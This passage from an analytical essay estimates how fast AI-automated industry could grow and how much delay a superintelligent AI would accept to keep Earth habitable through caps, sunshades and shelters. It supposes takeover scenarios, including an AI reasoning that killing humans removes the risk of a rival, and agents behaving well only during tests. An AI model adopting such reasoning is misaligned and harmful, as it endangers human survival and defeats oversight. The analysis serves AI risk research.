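The power system is also only a design. Nobody yet produces this kind of perovskite cell on a large scale. One of the battery's catalysts has worked for hundreds of hours in tests, but would have to last a year. Binder used an AI model to help design the system and to estimate the lightest possible version of 36 kinds of plant. He describes the figures as design targets. They are reasonable targets, since most of the plants he checked weigh at least a sixth as much as their present-day equivalents, but a real factory could easily be heavier.

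Some materials would run short early. Building 100 trillion watts of this system, about five times today's total energy use, would take more caesium and iodine than current reserves contain. Tin would run short at about ten times that scale. Seawater holds plenty of iodine, and engineers might find a panel that needs no caesium, but developing either alternative would take time.

### Learning curves, rats and fruit flies

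In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Rose Hadshar also estimate that automated industry would double in about a year at first. They note that American manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half the value of its buildings and machines, so it could replace them all in roughly two years. Good management by AI might cut that to a year or less.

They check this against the cost of a robot. A humanoid that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months. Building the factories to make so many robots would lengthen the payback time to one to two years, but savings on human engineers and managers would shorten it to about one.

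This agreement with Binder is weaker support than it seems, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the manufacturing calculation. Their version is also much cruder, since it treats the value of all manufactured goods, including products such as breakfast cereal, as if it could all be turned into new factories.

Davidson and Hadshar expect output to rise about tenfold even before robots take over the work, as AI gives human workers detailed instructions, improves how firms run and draws office workers into manual jobs. A reader pointed out that most of the world's workers already do manual jobs, so moving office workers could not double their number. Electricity supply could also limit this growth. In Binder's model, which assumes full automation, it would take about seven years to increase tenfold.

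The case for much faster growth later relies on learning curves. In most industries, the cost of each unit halves after production doubles between one and five times. Halving the cost of a robot would let the same industry build twice as many, so the doubling time would halve too. If the doubling time started at one year and halved after every three doublings, energy use would take under six years to match the sunlight Earth absorbs. It would take nearly thirteen if the doubling time stayed at one year.

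But the learning curves don't lead to doubling times of days as easily as Davidson and Hadshar suggest. Davidson and Hadshar count 30 doublings, from the fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots built so far to the 100 trillion they think sunlight could power. Power stations and steelworks start from a much larger base. Running that many robots would take 10¹⁶ W, only about nine doublings from today's energy use. If costs halved with every three doublings, a doubling time of one year would shrink only to about six weeks by then. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that factories and infrastructure might improve more slowly than robots and hold back growth.

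The most aggressive case also shows how far the estimates extrapolate beyond the data. If costs halved with every doubling of production, the number of robots would eventually double in less than a second, which no factory could achieve.

Their other evidence comes from animals. In good conditions, fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar chose animals with brains because bacteria, which double in hours, might be too simple to build complicated things. The flies and rats show that a complicated moving body can physically copy itself within weeks.

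Rats are a poor comparison for a whole economy, though, because they don't produce their own energy. They eat food that plants have made, much as a robot factory might assemble parts from outside suppliers. Plants and algae are a fairer comparison. One reader mentioned duckweed, a floating plant that can double in a day or two using sunlight. Binder observes that the fastest algae double every couple of hours but can't generate electricity or carry energy over long distances. Living things also build themselves at mild temperatures from a few common elements, whereas an economy like ours has to smelt metal and make silicon chips.

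Another reader made the opposite complaint, that evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible replicator and a superintelligence could beat it. That may be true, but the reader didn't estimate how much faster a superintelligence's replicators would be. The animals are a reason not to dismiss doubling times of weeks, but they aren't evidence about whether anyone could design machines that achieve them.

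### Whether one hard industry could hold back the rest

If every machine needs chips and chip production doubles only every three years, the number of machines will eventually double only every three years, however fast everything else can grow. Energy use would then take about 38 years to match the sunlight Earth absorbs, instead of 13. A single slow industry could therefore delay the danger by decades, unless machines could be built with fewer chips.

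A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought advanced chips were a likely bottleneck because the industry is complex and new plants take a long time to build. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so the economy could make up for long waiting times by building more chip plants early. He admitted that he had not studied the matter in detail, and that his tables might hide the problem inside a larger category.

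The reader's worry is reasonable, because a missing part can stop a robot from working even if it makes up only 1 percent of the robot's cost, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Another reader suggested using older kinds of chip, which are easier to produce. That might keep the robots working, but AI would need more chips and more electricity to do the same work.

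Jones and Tonetti find that most past productivity growth came from rapidly improving machines, and that automation helps mainly by moving tasks to machines from slowly improving humans. But in their model, the tasks machines can't do are weak links that limit growth. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. That is a good answer for the first few years. Twentyfold growth is a little over four doublings, which might be enough to cover much of the world's farmland with solar panels but not to overheat the planet.

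Overlooking a bottleneck can make a growth forecast too low as well as too high. In Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, the economist Phil Trammell points out that an overlooked bottleneck may already have been slowing the economy for years. If AI removed it, growth could be faster than forecasters expected.

Raw materials are harder to judge over many doublings. Binder estimates mining costs only up to an economy ten times today's size, or just over three doublings. By then, mined copper ore would contain about 0.15 percent metal, compared with 0.5 percent today. Below about 0.1 percent, most copper is bound up in ordinary rock, and extracting it might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring. Gold and silver may be a bigger problem, since one reader calculated that getting today's supply from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces.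 Nobody has shown that yearly doubling could continue for the eight or more doublings needed to produce deadly waste heat.

Demand might also run out while people remain in charge. One reader wondered who would buy a car every other day. Others replied that rival states could put unlimited output into weapons, but the first reader thought this was a special case rather than how an economy normally develops.

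Binder argues in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that anyone who forecasts slow growth is in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, which is "a claim about technology rather than economics". He is largely right about growth of 2 or 3 percent a year, because none of the delays or shortages in his model slows an automated economy to anywhere near that rate. But doubts about how quickly society will adopt AI are also reasons to doubt that the full automation he assumes will happen. Grilo (2026) makes this criticism briefly in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, writing that Binder's analyses show such an explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood".

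### When energy use would reach dangerous levels

Waste heat equal to 1 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs would eventually warm the planet by more than 2°C, and 10 percent would be within the range that could start a runaway greenhouse effect. The table starts from today's energy use and assumes that industry can already grow at the given rate.

| Doubling time | 1% of absorbed sunlight | 10% | 100% | What the rate rests on |
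|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 12 years | 19 years | 25 years | Known production methods, with electric power or high consumption |
| One year | 6 years | 9 years | 13 years | Known production methods, with nearly all output reinvested |
| One year at first, halving after every three doublings | 4.5 years | 5.3 years | 5.7 years | Learning curves from past industries, which may not continue |
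| One month | 6 months | 9 months | 13 months | Energy limit for a solar design that nobody has built |
| Ten days | 60 days | 93 days | 127 days | The fastest energy limits and comparisons with animals |

Only the rates in the first two rows are based on known production technology, and even those assume AI and robots that can do all industrial work, which don't exist yet. Binder's slow start would add about four years to each figure in the one-year row, so energy use would match absorbed sunlight after about 17 years. The last two rows also leave out the years it might take to invent the machines and build the first factories.

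The fast rows are also weak because Binder's month and ten-day limits are for solar panels on the ground. Panels covering all the world's land would produce only about 5 percent as much power as Earth absorbs from the Sun. To reach 10 or 100 percent, industry would need panels across the oceans, a huge number of reactors, or power from space. Binder thinks reactors are poorly suited to such rapid growth because they are large and slow to build. The best-known plan for collecting power in space involves dismantling Mercury, and its collectors would double only about every eight months.

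Industrial growth over a period of weeks is a more credible threat to farmland than to the climate. If energy use doubled every ten days and all the new power came from solar panels laid edge to edge, the panels would cover an area equal to all the world's cropland in about 50 days and all its land in about 83.

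## Ways to expand that keep Earth habitable, and the delay they cause

An industry that doubled every ten days could cover the world's farmland with solar panels within two months. It could also leave the farmland alone and keep growing if it put its new machines elsewhere. An AI with a slight motive to spare people would have several ways to do so, which differ in how much of Earth they save and how long they would delay the AI's other plans.

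### Capping industry on Earth

Suppose an AI limits waste heat on Earth to 1 percent of the sunlight the planet absorbs and builds everything else in space. The cap would be 1.2 × 10¹⁵ W, about 64 times the energy people use today, so energy use could double six times before reaching it. Earth would eventually warm by a little over 2°C on top of the warming from greenhouse gases. That would harm a great many people, but most farms and forests could survive it.

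A cap on heat would not protect farmland by itself. To supply that much power, solar panels laid edge to edge would have to cover about a fifth of all land, twice the area of the world's cropland. The AI would also have to keep its panels in deserts or at sea, or use reactors.

Heat gives even an indifferent AI a reason to leave Earth early. Earth can lose heat only to space, through a surface of fixed size. Once industry reaches the cap, two and a half to five more doublings might set off a runaway greenhouse, and a steam-filled atmosphere would make it very hard to keep machines cool. In space, industry can add radiators in proportion to its machines. A flat radiator at 27°C sheds about 900 W per square metre, counting both sides, so radiators with the combined area of Peru could shed as much heat as the cap allows on the whole Earth.

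Solar power has a similar limit. As Balbi and Lingam note, an industry that needs more solar power than its planet's surface can provide has to put panels in space or redirect extra sunlight to the ground. The extra sunlight would heat the planet further.

### Where the new machines could go

The Moon is about three days away. Launching a kilogram from it takes about 3 million joules, compared with 63 million from Earth. The Moon's rocks contain plenty of oxygen, silicon, aluminium and iron but very little carbon or nitrogen, and most of its surface is dark for two weeks at a time. Mercury gets almost seven times as much sunlight per square metre as the Moon and is rich in metal, but the simplest route there takes three and a half months. Some asteroids hold water and carbon, though most are small and far apart.

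A 1980 NASA study described a lunar factory that would build copies of itself. The first one would weigh 100 tonnes, run on about 2 million watts and take a year to make a copy, but it would still need electronics and precision parts from Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg cite both this study and a much slower design from the same year, Freitas's 500-tonne space probe. The probe would have taken 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathered fuel so slowly.

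Moving industry off Earth preserves more than any other option, but only while the AI keeps to the cap. One more power station on Earth will often be easier to build than one on the Moon, so an AI that cared only slightly about people might raise the cap repeatedly. Machines in space could also harm Earth later by blocking its sunlight.

### The case for growing on Earth first

Earth already has mines, power stations, chip factories and millions of people who know how to run them. It also has air and water to carry heat away from machines, whereas a factory on the Moon would need large radiators from the start. Binder estimates in *The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics* that energy production on Earth would take roughly four years to double for the first time, even with these advantages. A small factory on the Moon would start with far less equipment and far fewer skilled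 workers.

Power would be easier to get in space. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* describes a thin plastic solar panel that takes 28 hours on the ground to generate the energy used to make it. In space near Earth, where sunlight can be constant, it would take about four hours and need no batteries. A large rocket might burn 3 billion joules of fuel for each kilogram it sent to a high orbit. At that rate, launching a square metre of panel would use as much energy as the panel generates in 13 days. The panels would also have to withstand strong ultraviolet light, and the Moon has too little carbon to make much plastic.

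The argument for starting on Earth is convincing for the first few years, but an AI could start there without ruining the planet. Industry can double six times before it reaches the cap, which would take at least six years if it doubled once a year. The AI could use that time to develop factories for the Moon.

### Shading Earth

An AI could let industry on Earth grow past the cap if it also blocked some sunlight. Waste heat equal to 10 percent of absorbed sunlight would not warm the planet if a sunshade removed 10 percent of the sunlight.

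The best place for a shade is about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth toward the Sun, where the gravity of the Sun and Earth lets an object keep pace with Earth. Blocking 1 percent of sunlight from there takes about 1.5 million square kilometres of shade. In 2006 the astronomer Roger Angel proposed a cloud of trillions of small, thin discs that would weigh 20 million tonnes and block nearly 2 percent. Scaled up to block 10 percent, the cloud would weigh about 110 million tonnes. An industry at the cap could launch that much with three or four days' worth of its energy.

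A shade that blocked all wavelengths equally would dim the visible light that crops need, so a better one would block only infrared, which carries about half of the Sun's energy. This might offset waste heat equal to as much as half of the sunlight Earth absorbs, but it would still give the AI fewer than six doublings beyond the cap.

Shades could also offset the warming caused by a swarm of solar collectors. The partial sphere that Peters designed would warm Earth by almost 3°C, which a shade that blocked about 4 percent of sunlight could cancel.

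Shading is dangerous because the waste heat and the shade have to stay in balance. A shade at that point would drift away within months unless something steered it. If it failed while waste heat was at 10 percent, Earth would start to warm by about 0.8°C a year and might eventually enter a runaway greenhouse. If the machines stopped and the shade stayed, the oceans might eventually freeze.

### Letting sunlight through a swarm, or replacing it

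An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose only a tiny share of the Sun's light, but the swarm's waste heat would still make Earth too hot to live on. If a complete swarm radiated its heat evenly, Earth would receive about twice as much energy as it does now, half as sunlight through the gap and half as infrared from the swarm. The extra heat could start a runaway greenhouse effect when the swarm was only 4 percent complete, about three years before it was finished if it doubled in size every eight months.

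To avoid this, the AI would have to direct more than 99 percent of that infrared away from Earth. Radiators above or below the plane of Earth's orbit could face away from that plane, with insulation behind them. These one-sided radiators would need about twice the area of two-sided ones, or would have to run hotter.

Debris from collisions could also close the gap. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) quotes the astronomer Brian Lacki, who points out that a swarm needs orbits at many angles and that only so many belts can fit without crossing. Objects on crossing orbits can collide at close to their orbital speed, which is 48 kilometres a second at Mercury's distance from the Sun. At that speed, a one-kilogram fragment carries as much energy as 275 kilograms of TNT.

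The AI could supply artificial light instead of leaving a gap. *Dyson Spheres around White Dwarfs* (2015) describes a hypothetical sphere around a small, dead star, with people living on the outside, where the star's light doesn't reach. Lamps, or pipes carrying light through the sphere, could give them day and night. On a darkened Earth, lamps bright enough to replace the useful part of sunlight on all cropland would need about 2 × 10¹⁵ W, over a hundred times today's energy use. Growing edible bacteria on hydrogen could feed everyone with a fifth of today's energy use.

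Either method could keep people alive if the AI also kept Earth warm, but forests and ocean life would die unless the AI lit them too. A long power failure would be deadly because the world's stored grain would last only about seven months.

### Shelters on a ruined Earth

An AI could also let the surface become unlivable and keep people in sealed shelters. The shelters would have to recycle air and water, produce food and stay cool. A nuclear missile submarine weighs about 120 tonnes per crew member, so 100 tonnes per person is a reasonable first guess for the weight of a shelter. At that weight, shelters for eight billion people would total 800 billion tonnes.

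People now produce about 30 billion tonnes of buildings, roads and goods a year, so today's industry would take 27 years to build the shelters. If production grew in proportion to energy use, an industry at the cap could build them in five months, and one 320 times today's size could build them in a month. An industry that large would release enough heat to eventually warm Earth by more than 10°C, but the oceans would initially limit the warming to about 0.4°C a year. The AI could therefore build the shelters before the heat became deadly.

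Saving everyone would be much harder than preventing extinction. Shelters for a million people would weigh 100 million tonnes, which an industry at the cap could produce in half an hour. An AI that cared only about the survival of the species might build only those shelters and let billions of people die.

The AI would also have to move people into the shelters. The world's airlines carry about five billion passengers a year, so flying everyone to a few large shelters could take longer than building them. Many small shelters near cities would avoid that delay. But many people would refuse to go, and the AI would have to wait, force them or leave them to die.

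If a sealed shelter's air supply or cooling failed, everyone inside could die. Cooling gets harder as the surface heats up. To remove each joule of heat from a room at 25°C, a perfect cooling system would need a quarter of a joule of work if it were 100°C outside and 1.3 joules if it were 400°C. Real machines need more. Humans have never kept a sealed habitat running for even two years without outside supplies, so the people inside would depend entirely on the AI's engineering and its continued willingness to maintain the shelters.

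### How long a habitable Earth would delay expansion

Suppose the AI has reached the cap on Earth and launches a small self-copying factory, or seed. If each doubling takes a time *T*, the seed matches Earth's capped industry after:

t = T × log₂(P_cap / P_seed)

Here P_cap is the power used at the cap, P_seed is the power the seed starts with, and the log₂ term is the number of doublings between them. Armstrong and Sandberg begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, which would supply about 3 × 10⁹ W if they converted a third of the sunlight into useful power.

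| What the AI launches | Doublings to match the cap | If it doubles every year | If it doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 100-tonne factory like NASA's | 29 | 29 years | 29 months |
| One square kilometre of panels | 19 | 19 years | 19 months |
| A thousandth of the capped industry | 10 | 10 years | 10 months |
| A tenth of the capped industry | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 3.3 months |

A larger seed saves a lot of time. If each kilogram of equipment ran on 10 watts, a seed one-thousandth the size of the capped industry would weigh 120 million tonnes. Sending it to the Moon by rocket would take more than a million flights and about as much energy as the capped industry uses in three and a half days. The AI could also launch a seed earlier. A seed launched when industry was at today's size would have doubled six times by the time Earth reached the cap.

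None of these seeds catches up within Greenblatt's figure of less than a month. The square kilometre of panels would have to double every 1.6 days to catch up that quickly.

But the time needed to catch up is not the same as the delay from sparing Earth. An AI that ruined Earth would also have to move into space to keep growing. Suppose it stays until its waste heat equals all the sunlight Earth absorbs, which is 6.6 doublings past the cap, and then ships the same share of its industry into space as the careful AI did. Its head start comes only from having made those 6.6 doublings on Earth. The delay for the careful AI is therefore:

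delay = 6.6 × (doubling time in space − doubling time on Earth)

If industry grows as fast in space as on Earth, sparing Earth causes no delay. If it takes twice as long to double in space, the delay is 6.6 years when industry on Earth doubles every year and 6.6 months when it doubles every month.

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that keeping people in shelters would probably delay expansion by less than a month. This is plausible if the AI first builds an industry hundreds of times larger than today's, shelters need no more than about 100 tonnes per person, and people enter them quickly. It does not require industry to double every few weeks.

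Keeping all of Earth habitable would delay expansion by less than a month only if each doubling of industry in space took less than about four and a half days longer than a doubling on Earth. That would be hard to achieve if each doubling takes a year, but much easier if industry doubles in days or weeks, as Forethought thinks it eventually might. If industry on Earth doubled every year, industry in space would have to double in less than about 14 months to keep the delay under a year. Nobody has built a factory in space that could show whether this is realistic.

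### How much of the universe slips away

An AI that wanted to use as many galaxies as possible would permanently lose some by waiting, because the universe is expanding. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates that the region people could ever affect shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year. The region contains roughly 20 billion galaxies, so a year's delay would lose three or four of them, and a million years' delay would lose only 0.02 percent.

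By this estimate, a month's delay loses about a sixtieth of a billionth of an AI's eventual resources. Greenblatt's guess that sheltering people would use up well under a billionth is therefore correct if the delay is a month or even a year. His guess that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth is correct for delays of up to five years, but the 6.6-year delay would lose slightly more than a billionth.

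Delay reduces the number of reachable galaxies by about the same share for slower spacecraft, even though they can reach far fewer. Armstrong and Sandberg count 4.1 billion galaxies within reach of probes launched at 99 percent of the speed of light, and 116 million at half the speed of light. At Ord's rate, a little under one galaxy would move out of reach of the faster probes per year of delay, and about one every 40 years for the slower ones.

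In his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that each second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for a hundred trillion human lives. Yet he concluded that cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

Some waiting could even help the AI reach more of the universe. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, finds that over a journey of a billion light-years, flying faster by roughly a billionth of the speed of light makes up for launching a year late. Ord adds that a year's wait would also be justified if it improved the chance of surviving until launch by one part in 5 billion. An AI that expected to spend years improving its spacecraft might be able to build shelters in that time without delaying its launch.

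Ord's comparison can also favor killing people. If leaving humanity alive carried a one-in-a-billion chance of ruining the AI's plans, perhaps because people built a rival, that risk would outweigh five years of delay. An AI that could shelter people safely would lose very little by doing so, but one that saw any real danger in them might have a much stronger reason than the delay to kill them deliberately.

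The loss rate also depends on dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. Ord assumes that dark energy's density stays constant. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there might be no limit to how many galaxies an AI could eventually reach, and delay would matter even less. If dark energy grew stronger, it could tear galaxies apart within a finite time, which would give the AI more reason to hurry.

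### Why impatience reverses the conclusion

All these figures assume the AI cares as much about what happens in a billion years as about what happens tomorrow. The table compares this patient AI with two that value each year less than the one before.

| Delay | Patient AI's loss of reachable galaxies | Loss if value falls 1% a year | Loss if value falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.02 billionths | 0.08% | 0.9% |
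| 1 year | 0.2 billionths | 1% | 10% |
| 6.6 years | 1.3 billionths | 6% | 50% |
| 19 years | 3.8 billionths | 17% | 86% |

By its own goals, even the mildly impatient AI loses about 50 million times as much from a month's delay as the patient one. A motive worth a billionth of its resources would be far too weak to make it wait. A month's delay would lose less than a billionth of the future's value only if that value fell by less than about one part in 80 million a year.

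The number of galaxies would also be irrelevant to an impatient AI. Light takes 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. An AI whose concern for the future fell by 1 percent a year would place almost no value on anything that happened there. It would care mostly about the next few centuries, so a faster start on Earth could matter more to it than all the distant galaxies combined.

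### What would settle the dispute

The most useful missing number is how much longer industry would take to double in space than on Earth. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AIs might become but have rarely worked out how difficult it would be to build something like a Dyson swarm. It suggests choosing a specific technology, specifying how many AIs there are and what they can do, and estimating how long they would need to build it. The only public example it identifies is Binder's work on power supplies.

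Researchers could apply the same method to a lunar factory by listing every part it needs, working out which ones it could make from lunar rock, and estimating how long it would take to copy itself. A small factory on the Moon could then test the estimate. If each copy required a tenth of its mass to be imported from Earth, rockets would limit the factory's growth. If each copy needed only a few kilograms of chips from Earth and the factory could double in a year or so, an AI could keep Earth habitable with little delay to its expansion.

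Shelters would be easier to test because engineers could build them now. A sealed habitat that supported a hundred people for ten years would show how much equipment each person needs and which parts fail first.

An AI's patience would be harder to measure. Researchers could give AI agents long-running tasks in which pausing to protect bystanders reduces the final result by a tiny, known amount, and then vary the length of the pause. Refusal to wait would be a warning sign, but willingness to wait would be weaker evidence of safety, because a superintelligence might have different goals from the agents tested or might behave well only during tests.
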